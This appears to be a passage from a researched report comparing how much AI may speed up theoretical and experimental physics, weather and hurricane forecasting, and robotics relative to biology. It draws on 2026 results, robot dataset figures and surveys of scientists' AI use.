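The June 2030 start date comes from CERN's revised accelerator schedule, and the dates for the council's decision and the end of the LHC come from CERN (2026). CERN's *Future Circular Collider* gives the late 2040s for the new ring's first collisions, while its *Feasibility Study for the Future Circular Collider is now finalized* gives the mid-2040s. Either date would leave CERN without a collider at the energy frontier for several years.

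AI could help design the magnets and plan the tunnel. It seems less likely to speed up the decision, which depends on national budgets and on public consultations in France and Switzerland.

### Why a better theory cannot replace the data

Suppose two theories, A and B, both fit everything physicists have measured. The standard rule for updating beliefs is:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

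If both theories make the data equally probable, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. A more intelligent physicist can't change that by thinking longer about the same data.

One real example is the strength of the Higgs boson's interaction with itself. On a scale where current theory predicts 1, LHC data so far allow anything from roughly −1 to 7, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2. A rival theory that predicts 1.5 therefore fits about as well. Physicists expect to cut the standard error to about 0.3 by 2041. The two predictions would then differ by less than two standard errors, and particle physicists usually require five before they claim a discovery. Reaching five would take a standard error of 0.1. Random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so that would require about nine times as much data as the whole upgraded run will supply.

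Theorists can still do useful work without new collisions. They might prove that one of the theories contradicts itself, or notice that the two disagree about something physicists have already measured. Einstein's theory explained a decades-old measurement, and AI may find other cases like it.

Better analysis also gets more out of each collision. In 2019 physicists expected the upgraded LHC to measure the self-interaction to within about 50%. By 2025 they expected better than 30%, largely because of better methods, many of which use machine learning. Getting the same improvement from data alone would have taken nearly three times as many collisions.

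AI could also make better choices about which collisions to keep. CERN expects more than five billion proton interactions a second after the upgrade, far too many to store. Each experiment uses a fast filter called a trigger to decide what to record, and physicists can never analyse what it discards. A trigger that recognised unexpected events might find particles that current triggers miss.

### The gluon formula

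AI has made much faster progress in theoretical physics. The first result to get wide attention, from OpenAI in February 2026, concerns the scattering amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the force binding atomic nuclei. Physicists use these amplitudes to calculate how likely each outcome of a collision is.

Textbook arguments suggested that, in the simplest approximation, a gluon amplitude is always zero when one gluon spins in one direction relative to its motion and all the others spin in the opposite direction. These arguments rely on choosing a reference direction that makes everything cancel. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the gluons line up in a special way, this choice would mean dividing by zero, so the arguments fail and the amplitude can be nonzero.

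The physicists worked out the formulas by hand for up to six gluons, getting 2 terms for four gluons, 8 for five and 32 for six. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these formulas for one type of decay, spotted a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. For six gluons, a product of four factors replaces the 32 terms. An internal OpenAI model then arrived at the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

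The physicists confirmed that the formula satisfies a standard recursion, which builds the amplitude for many gluons out of amplitudes for fewer. They also checked that when one gluon's energy falls to zero, the formula reduces correctly to the one for the remaining gluons. Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that they spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it and writing it up. An earlier ChatGPT model had failed at the problem the previous spring.

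No collider will test this formula directly, because the special alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a space-time with two dimensions of time. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explains why the amplitudes still vanish in general. The formula may help theorists understand the structure of their equations. In March, researchers used GPT-5.2 Pro to extend it to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, according to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026).

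It is also hard to say how much time the model saved. Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, told Harvard that the team might have found a trick the next day, or "maybe we'd have never gotten it".

### A year's calculation in two weeks, and nine loops in days

In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz gives a clearer estimate of the speedup. He guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle-theory calculation and finished a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, about 26 times faster. The paper took more than 110 drafts, and Claude's work was sloppy, so Schwartz needed his own expertise to catch the errors. This was one paper on a problem that suited the method, so the result is weak evidence of how fast particle theory as a whole is moving.

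By autumn, AI needed much less supervision. In August, the former particle theorist Matt von Hippel had dismissed AI's results up to then as student-level in 4gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026). He named some problems that would change his mind if AI solved them, including calculating a six-particle amplitude to nine loops in a simplified relative of the theories that describe real particles.

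Loops are successive corrections that bring a calculation closer to the exact answer, and each takes far more work than the last. Most calculations in particle physics stop at two or three. In this simplified theory, a team led by Lance Dixon of Stanford had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, about one every two and a half years.

Claude reached nine loops within weeks of the challenge. According to a Chinese news report, *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), two Anthropic physicists gave Claude a one-sentence prompt and then asked only for a progress report every few hours. Claude ran for several days, using a method that Dixon and others had developed, which starts with a large set of candidate functions and rules out those that break physical laws. It did the calculation by two independent routes, which agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Each route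 cost $1,000 to $2,000, and Dixon verified the result.

Von Hippel (2026) explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that he wanted a problem that researchers knew in principle how to solve, but whose computation seemed out of reach. Claude's nine-loop result is therefore strong evidence that AI can carry out hard calculations, and weaker evidence that it can find new ideas. Von Hippel also writes on 4gravitons that he doubts AI could have done the calculation six months earlier. Another problem on his list is whether N=8 supergravity, a theory of gravity, gives infinite answers at seven loops.

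OpenAI has also announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time. DeBardeleben reports that the company used as many as 10,000 agents to produce it. Real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speeds, so engineers can keep using the equations.

### Checking theory without an experiment

Current models have largely mastered the textbook part of the subject. For *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics, at graduate level and just above. Of the 39 models they tested, 12 solved more than 95% of the problems, and one solved them all. When strong models failed, they sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asked for. In some cases,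 a model reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it.

That second fault matters more in research, where there is no answer key. Theoretical physicists usually have no equivalent of Lean either. *DualityCert* (2026) points out that physicists do not derive many of their central results from fixed axioms, so a checker has to rely on the field's own consistency tests. The gluon and nine-loop results both came with good tests. A proposal for what dark matter is made of could pass every consistency test and still be wrong.

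People also chose the question in each of these cases. Strominger picked a problem he could state clearly, and von Hippel took his from a list that specialists already considered important. Agrawal and colleagues expected AI to struggle to find questions and ideas in theoretical physics. They were too pessimistic about ideas, at least for problems like the gluon formula, but nobody has yet tested their claim about questions nearly as thoroughly.

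### Experiments designed by AI

AI can also supply measurements indirectly, by designing better instruments. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for new layouts of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts, each with its own distances and reflectivities to adjust.

Because there were far too many layouts to try one at a time, the three physicists simulated a large grid of components in which unneeded parts can be made transparent, so a single adjustable design contains a huge number of layouts. Their software, Urania, started thousands of searches from different settings, improved each design step by step and removed parts that made no difference. The searches took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

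Urania found 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, even after the physicists had optimised Voyager for the same task. The best design for detecting supernovae was on average about 1.6 times as sensitive as Voyager. Detecting events 1.6 times as far away means covering about four times the volume of space, and Krenn and colleagues calculate that the design would detect 3.8 times as many supernovae. For the aftermath of neutron star collisions, a design that was on average 4.1 times as sensitive could detect nearly 69 times as many events.

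These gains exist only in simulation, and a real detector has sources of noise that the main comparison leaves out. But most of the designs would fit the existing LIGO sites without major changes, so physicists could try them much sooner than they could build a new collider. Google DeepMind and LIGO physicists have already tested a different AI method on the real detector. In 2025 they reported in *Science* that a controller trained by trial and error steadied LIGO's mirrors, cutting one source of noise by a factor of 30 or more.

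Physicists can test a design even sooner when the experiment is small. In 2016, Krenn and colleagues in Vienna published Melvin, a program that designs experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. By 2018, physicists had built one of its designs and created a kind of entanglement that nobody had produced before.

Physicists can also let software run a small experiment. In 2016 an Australian team had a machine-learning program adjust the lasers that cool atoms into a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state in which they behave as a single quantum object. The program needed about a tenth as many attempts as an earlier automatic method. Each attempt takes a minute or less, so one laboratory could make about 50,000 in the five weeks it takes to edit *Pex19* in mouse cells. But building the apparatus often takes a year or more, so answering questions that need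 different equipment would take much longer.

### Weather and hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is a physical science in which AI has already overtaken older methods. Forecasters traditionally divide the atmosphere into boxes, measure its present state as well as they can, and use supercomputers to solve the equations for air, heat and water in each box. AI models instead learn from past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours, then repeat the prediction to forecast further ahead. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, makes a ten-day forecast in 40 six-hour steps, which takes less than a minute on one chip.

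Much of the models' success comes from an unusually good archive. Satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations have changed greatly over the decades, so their raw records are inconsistent. The European weather centre fed decades of these observations through one modern physics model to produce a consistent, hour-by-hour record of the global atmosphere. GraphCast was trained on 39 years of this record, or about 57,000 snapshots at six-hour intervals. AI forecasting therefore grew directly out of physics-based forecasting, and most AI models still depend on it for their starting conditions.

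Forecasters also learn quickly whether they were right, since they can check a five-day forecast after five days. Weather centres have scored their forecasts in standard ways for decades. A developer can test a new model on a year left out of its training data, then run it alongside existing models. In this respect forecasting resembles protein structure prediction, which has a public archive and blind tests, but weather forecasts are tested every day.

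Hurricanes were a harder case because there are far fewer of them. DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on the global record. In DeepMind's tests, published in June 2025, the model predicted storms' paths five days ahead about as accurately as the European centre's leading physics-based model did three and a half days ahead. During the 2025 Atlantic season it also predicted paths better, on average, than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. One season is a small sample, but the Center's forecasters could see the model's predictions when they made their own.

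Before AI, weather forecasts gained about one day of useful range per decade. If hurricane forecasts were improving at a similar pace, the extra day and a half in DeepMind's tests represents about 15 years of progress. Competitive AI weather models date from about 2022, so making that progress in the three years to 2025 would mean an acceleration factor of roughly 5. People also benefit immediately, because forecasts don't need clinical trials.

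Further gains in forecasting may be smaller because the atmosphere is chaotic, which makes detailed forecasts useless after about two weeks. AI models can also fail on weather unlike anything in their training data. In 2025 researchers removed the strongest hurricanes from a model's training data, and it underestimated the strongest storms in the test. Better forecasts also do not explain why a storm strengthens, so meteorologists' understanding may be advancing more slowly than their predictions.

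### Which parts of physics could outpace biology

Theoretical physics could easily speed up more than laboratory biology, if progress means completing calculations and proving formulas. Schwartz's factor of 26 for one paper is well above Amodei's factor of 10 for biology, and it came from a model that is now a year old. Finding out which theories are true of nature will be much slower, because that depends on experiments.

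Where physicists have good equations or a long, consistent record, simulation and forecasting could advance faster than most of biology, in both discovery and use. Small physics experiments could also match or outpace cell biology, because lasers and atoms respond faster than cells grow. That advantage is smaller when each test needs a new sample, as in the search for new superconductors.

AI will probably speed up observational physics unevenly. It can search existing surveys as it searches DNA databases, and it can sort the changes in the sky that the Rubin Observatory in Chile flags, up to 10 million each night. But astronomers still have to wait for rare events such as nearby supernovae. The last supernova visible to the naked eye was in 1987, when detectors caught about two dozen of its neutrinos. Our own galaxy produces only a few supernovae each century.

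Collider physics is very unlikely to keep up with biology. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, the ten years in Amodei's forecast would end in 2037. By then, on CERN's schedule, the upgraded LHC would have run for seven years and engineers would not have started installing its successor. Better triggers and analysis might be as useful as collecting several times as much data, but biologists can make similar improvements and also open more laboratories.

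## Whether robotics is slower than biology

An engineer can compare two versions of a robot hand's software in about seven hours, while collider physicists wait decades for a machine. Yet robotics often comes last in forecasts, mainly because robots are still bad at tasks people find easy.

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could already play draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Sight and movement have evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people manage both without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people find it difficult.

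In the month that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best language model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks in a leading test on real robots, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing.

But Moravec's paradox is about how hard physical skills are, not how fast they improve. An acceleration factor compares a field's rate of progress with its own past rate, and robot hands have improved slowly. Robots could improve ten times as fast as they used to and still be clumsy for years. Rodney Brooks recounts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that a computer-controlled hand was already stacking blocks at MIT in 1961. The most common robot hand today, two parallel fingers that open and close, dates from the mid-1960s.

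### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from text already on the internet, but nobody had been recording the exact movements a robot would need to learn for a task such as folding a towel. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated how far behind language models this lack of data leaves robots.

He first estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the training data of a large vision-language model, which handles both text and images. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens (pieces of words) make about 11 trillion words, which would take about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleeping. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At one year of data per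 year, robots would take 100,000 years to catch up.

Goldberg uses the figure to show the size of the gap, and he doesn't expect collection to stay that slow. He prefers to give robots narrow jobs now and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from robots that sort parcels. Those robots combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning algorithms that use geometry and physics. He is less hopeful about video because software struggles to work out precise finger movements from a flat image, even though YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage.

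Datasets have since grown by much more than one year of data per year. In IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, a Berkeley and Stanford researcher says the largest datasets used in research around 2023 held a few tens of hours. Open X, a shared collection from many laboratories, then reached about 2,000 hours. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* puts the training data for π0, a 2024 model from Physical Intelligence, at about 10,000 hours. The largest figures come from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi (2026) and from *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, by the American start-up Generalist.

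| Dataset | Reported | Hours | Years of non-stop recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X | 2023 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| π0 | 2024 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | over 100,000 | 11 |

Generalist and Xiaomi collected this much data mostly without robots. People wear cheap devices or hold robot-style grippers while they cook, pack or tidy up, and the devices record their movements. Xiaomi then added 7,200 hours from real robots in homes.

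Even Generalist's dataset is about 1,750 times smaller than Goldberg's target. In late 2025 the company was adding 10,000 hours a week, which would close the gap in about 1,700 years, or in about 11 years if the rate doubled every year. Paying more people to wear the devices could close it sooner. At $20 an hour, 100,000 years of recordings, or 876 million hours, would cost about $17.5 billion in wages, not much more than the $15 billion that the protein structures behind AlphaFold might have cost. The recordings would have to be varied, though, since Generalist finds that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

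Robots may also need much less data than that. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, quoted in Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, thinks it is fairer to compare robot datasets with those for models that handle images as well as text, which he said are about 10 to 100 times larger. If he was starting from roughly 10,000 hours, the target would be between 100,000 and a million hours, and Generalist is already within that range.

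### Touch, friction and wear

Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, however much they have. In 2025, the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla planned to teach their robots manual skills from videos of people doing tasks. Brooks argues that video leaves out most of what makes hands skilful.

His argument starts with speech recognition. Before engineers let software learn from huge amounts of speech, they split the sound into frequency bands, using what telephone companies had learned about which parts of a voice a listener needs. He finds similar preparation behind the successes with images and text. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, because people have never had a good way to record, store or replay it.

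Touch also carries a lot of information. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a Swedish experiment that Brooks describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled several attempts and took four times as long. Brooks expects it will take more than ten years for anyone to profitably deploy humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity.

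The match experiment partly counts against Brooks's argument, because the woman did light the match. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, which many robots can't. But a robot can practise the same movement thousands of times. His argument is strongest against learning from video alone. A group at MIT already collects touch data with a robot hand attached to a glove. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's and record what they press against. Brooks also has a stake in the question, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

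Robots could practise in simulation without any recordings, and this has worked well for robots that walk or fly. Handling objects is harder to simulate. Goldberg explains that grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic bumps, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Simulators are improving, however. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, writes for the chipmaker Nvidia that researchers now use them to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. Nvidia sells the tools, so its account is likely to be favourable.

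Wear is harder to solve, because better software can only reduce it. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. A finger joint that survived a million bends would last 58 days if it bent every five seconds around the clock. Each new design therefore needs a long endurance test, or a quicker substitute like the surrogate endpoints in drug trials. Jointed hands are also harder to control. In Google DeepMind's tests of its July 2026 robot model, a two-fingered gripper succeeded 89.6% of the time at precise insertion, while a five-fingered hand succeeded 40% of the time with a ziplock bag, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*. The tasks differ, so this is only a loose comparison, but DeepMind also calls multi-finger work challenging.

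### How robots learn a task

To teach a robot to fold T-shirts, a company might first have people steer it remotely through the task, perhaps hundreds of times, while software records the camera images and the position of every joint. Engineers then use these demonstrations to train a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and outputs the robot's next movements. Training adjusts the model until its movements are close to those in the demonstrations.

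Engineers usually start from a model that already connects words with pictures, so the robot doesn't have to learn what a shirt is. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7, from April 2026, combines a four-billion-parameter Google model with a smaller part that produces the movements.

Copying people doesn't teach a robot how to recover from its own mistakes. If it pulls a sleeve slightly too far, the shirt ends up in a position that no demonstrator left it in, and the robot's next movement is likely to be worse. Robots therefore also practise, and people correct them or score the results. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a model on 15,060 hours of recordings from 12 types of robot and then had it practise on real ones. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), when a person takes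 over, the training method pairs the robot's abandoned movement, as a bad example, with the person's correction, as a good one.

Labelling failed attempts can also make them useful. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes labelling each attempt with its speed and quality. The model can then learn from poor attempts without copying them, because the operator asks for a fast, high-quality attempt.

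This training also lets skills move between robots. Physical Intelligence had no recordings of its heavy two-armed industrial robot folding laundry, but π0.7 could fold shirts with it after learning from a much smaller robot. It succeeded as often as human operators who had an average of 375 hours of experience steering robots but were trying the task on the heavy robot for the first time. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance that barely appeared in its training data, the model did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

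### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Generalist has published the most detailed evidence that robots improve with data. It trained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of general data, gave each the same further training on particular tasks, and measured how far the predicted movements were from the correct ones. The error followed a power law:

error = (Dc ÷ D)^α

D is the amount of general data, while Dc and α are constants that Generalist fits to each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in data would cut the error by about 21%. Success on real robots also rose with data, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which version they were judging.

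Generalist reported much higher success rates for GEN-1 five months later. Each task needed only about an hour of data from the robot itself.

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. More data probably explains only part of the improvement, because Generalist changed its training methods at the same time. The company chose the tasks itself and says others it tried did not reach 99%.

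In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* tested how well a robot model learns from little data, using ten short tasks such as opening a zip or a jar. The model succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration lasting a few seconds, and 83% of the time after training on five minutes of data per task.

Other companies have found the same pattern. Xiaomi reports that errors fell steadily as it added data and made its model larger. Google DeepMind (2026) tested a small model on two robots that were new to it. With more hours of training data per task, its success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on one robot and from 6.7% to 53.3% on the other. The previous version of the model reached 33.3% and 6.7%.

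There is less evidence from real workplaces. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind's newest model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but DeepMind did not say how many attempts this covered or how fast the robot worked. If the line needed one set of parts a minute, the robot would fail once every 25 minutes on average.

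Some of the fastest progress in robotics has unexpectedly come from general language models. Playground compares robot-control systems across many benchmarks. In November 2026, its top two were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. These language models control a robot by writing code, which is closer to Goldberg's engineering than to learning from video. The leading system's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

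Playground calculates that, at the newer pace, within a year a language model would finish nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, taking about three minutes on each. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter. Most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart, so the older trend is the safer guide, although the newer one may be right. Public results don't show why these models gained so much. Playground suggests that AI companies may have started training them specifically to control robots.

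Physical Intelligence has tried some of the tests that sceptics proposed. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had suggested a "humanoid Olympics" of 15 tasks that an eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off their own hand. In December 2025, in "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics", Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of very difficult tasks by giving its latest model extra training. People would want a household robot to be ready for any task, which is harder than solving one after special training.

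### Fifty steps in a row

A robot that is good at each step can still be bad at the whole job. If each step works with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Raising a robot's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures to a tenth, which makes a 50-step task fairly dependable instead of unreliable. This is why impressive demonstrations can come years before useful products.

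The calculation overstates how often a robot fails if the robot can notice and fix its mistakes. If it fixes nine out of ten, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%. GEN-1 can already fix some mistakes. When a washer slips in its grip, for instance, the robot may put it down and pick it up again, or use its other hand.

People can also fix the mistakes that remain. Ambi's sorting robots drop a parcel a few times an hour, and human operators help out. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot worked by itself 92% of the time. Such robots can be profitable if one person looks after many of them and a mistake delays the work by a few seconds. A robot that carries hot soup to a frail person has to be far more reliable.

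### Why robotics could outpace medicine

Robots can become more reliable through repetition much faster than drug developers can gather evidence. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Ten robots that take 30 seconds per attempt would finish them in two and a half hours. A drug trial looking for an equally rare side effect needs about as many people, and researchers may have to follow each of them for months or years.

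Engineers can also copy an improvement to every compatible robot overnight, whereas each patient has to take a drug separately and may respond differently. Physical Intelligence released four major versions of its model, from π0 to π0.7, in less than 18 months. An average drug would still have been in phase 1 after that time. In October 2026 the company began letting customers upload their own data, adapt its models and run them on their own robots.

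Faster AI research also directly benefits robot software, much of which is now AI. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* suggests that AI systems that do AI research could produce breakthroughs in robotics. A better learning method might improve a robot within weeks, because it doesn't require waiting for cells to grow, as many biology experiments do.

For these reasons, robot software will probably speed up more than laboratory biology, and a new robot skill could reach a warehouse years before a new drug reaches a pharmacy. Robot hands are more likely to lag, because their designers have to wait for endurance tests.

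### Factories and safety

A new skill is only useful if there are robots to perform it. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, and factories installed about 540,000 that year. Some of these could run new software, since the industrial arms that folded laundry with π0.7 are a standard commercial model. But many are bolted in place behind fences and fitted with welding torches instead of grippers.

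Analysts estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, whereas carmakers produce around 90 million vehicles a year. If humanoid output doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to reach that level, and if it tripled every year, about eight. Suppliers would also have to build factories to make enough motors, gears, batteries and sensors. Robots that build robots might shorten this later, but people have to build the early ones. Drug companies rarely face this problem with pills, because one factory can make millions of doses.

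Safety rules are lighter for most robots than for drugs. In the United States, no agency has to approve a factory robot before a company sells it, although employers must keep workers safe, often by fencing the robot off. Surgical robots do need FDA clearance.

Robots that work among people are a harder case. Edwards (2025) reports in *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* that Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. A 70-kilogram robot that falls releases about as much energy as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 11 metres. Unlike a fixed arm, a walking robot can't switch off when something goes wrong, because it would fall.

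Driverless cars suggest how long it can take to deploy robots cautiously on public roads. Google began its project, now Waymo, in 2009 and opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. That took 11 years, slightly longer than an average drug spends in trials and review.

Proving such machines safe takes time partly because serious accidents are rare, so measuring their rate requires a lot of data. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A thousand cars driving 200 miles a day would need nearly four years, while 10,000 cars would need four and a half months. Manufacturing therefore limits safety testing as well as sales, and a company may be unable to justify building a large fleet until a small one has shown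 that the machines are safe. Household humanoids would face the same difficulty, and nobody has kept decades of accident statistics on how safely people do household tasks, such as folding laundry or helping a parent out of the bath.

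## What has been measured so far across fields

Speedups for single projects are hard to compare. Schwartz's factor of 26 applies to one physics paper, and Insilico's factor of about three to one stage of drug discovery. Several research groups have now each applied a single method to many sciences, which should make comparisons between fields fairer.

### Hours saved and ideas waiting for a test

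The broadest survey is *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other universities. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, and listed 2,690 specialised scientific models, such as AlphaFold.

On average, the scientists said AI saved them just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who works 45 hours a week would then do 52 hours' worth of work, or about 1.16 times as much. But some of the saved time goes to checking the AI's output. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it this way. Subtracting a quarter of the saved time lowers the factor to about 1.12.

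Even that figure may be too high. Codreanu and colleagues recruited their scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging how it affects their speed.

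About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

A science can make progress even as its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have 10 ideas a month and test 8 of them. With AI it has 20 ideas and tests 10. Its backlog now grows by 10 a month instead of 2, but it runs 25% more tests and can pick the best 10 ideas out of 20. The survey did not cover whether the extra ideas are any good.

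The survey in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) offers only a little evidence about differences between fields. Physical experiments or data collection held back nearly a quarter of all the scientists surveyed, compared with about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. This is weak evidence that AI will speed up biology more. But scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking, which suggests the opposite.

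Both differences could be partly due to chance. If 150 of the 637 scientists worked in the physical sciences and engineering, the one-third figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The "physical sciences" also include chemistry.

The difference between desk work and laboratory work is clearer. Scientists mostly used language models for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions and simulations. Neither kind of model carries out an experiment by itself. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

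### Gains that Anthropic has modelled

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September, then used an economic model to estimate how much output in particular fields would rise if scientists everywhere adopted today's AI. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), output would be 2.02 times as high in statistics, 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry.

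If AI did all non-physical work, the gaps would be much wider. Output would rise 15- or 16-fold in some computational fields, but only three- or fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where scientists spend about 40% of their time on physical work. This is in line with Jones's formulas, which give a ceiling of 2.5 when tasks cannot substitute for one another and 6.25 when θ is −1. Both ceilings assume that AI does the other 60% of tasks and that laboratories move their budgets accordingly.

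These estimates show much larger gains in computational fields than in biology, but nobody has observed those gains. The model also barely accounts for the quality of hypotheses, so it leaves out much of the gain Amodei expects.

Scientists rarely use Claude to come up with ideas. Radar Digital reports that idea generation made up 4.2% of research sessions in the ordinary version of Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code, its programming tool. Data analysis made up 33.7% and 48.1%. Yet the 528 scientists Anthropic interviewed thought ideas mattered most for new discoveries. OpenAI's researchers found a similar emphasis on routine work among 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026, *Science at the Frontier*).

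Liao and colleagues also report that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) says that 250 people answered, imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers are forecasts, and the percentage doesn't show how large a speedup scientists in each field expect.

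### AI against older methods of analysis

*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, by Gabriel Manso, Emma Fu and Neil Thompson of MIT, draws on 2,507 comparisons from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025. In each comparison, researchers had tried two methods on the same problem and reported how well each performed and how much computing it used. In 1,122 of the comparisons, a neural network replaced an older method.

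| Fields | Cases | Better and cheaper | Better but costlier | Worse but cheaper | Worse and costlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and space science | 193 | 38.3% | 31.1% | 21.8% | 8.8% |
| Physical modelling | 369 | 21.7% | 30.9% | 25.7% | 21.7% |
| Engineering, including robotics | 59 | 15.3% | 37.3% | 8.5% | 39.0% |
| Life sciences, including medicine | 251 | 8.0% | 64.5% | 4.0% | 23.5% |

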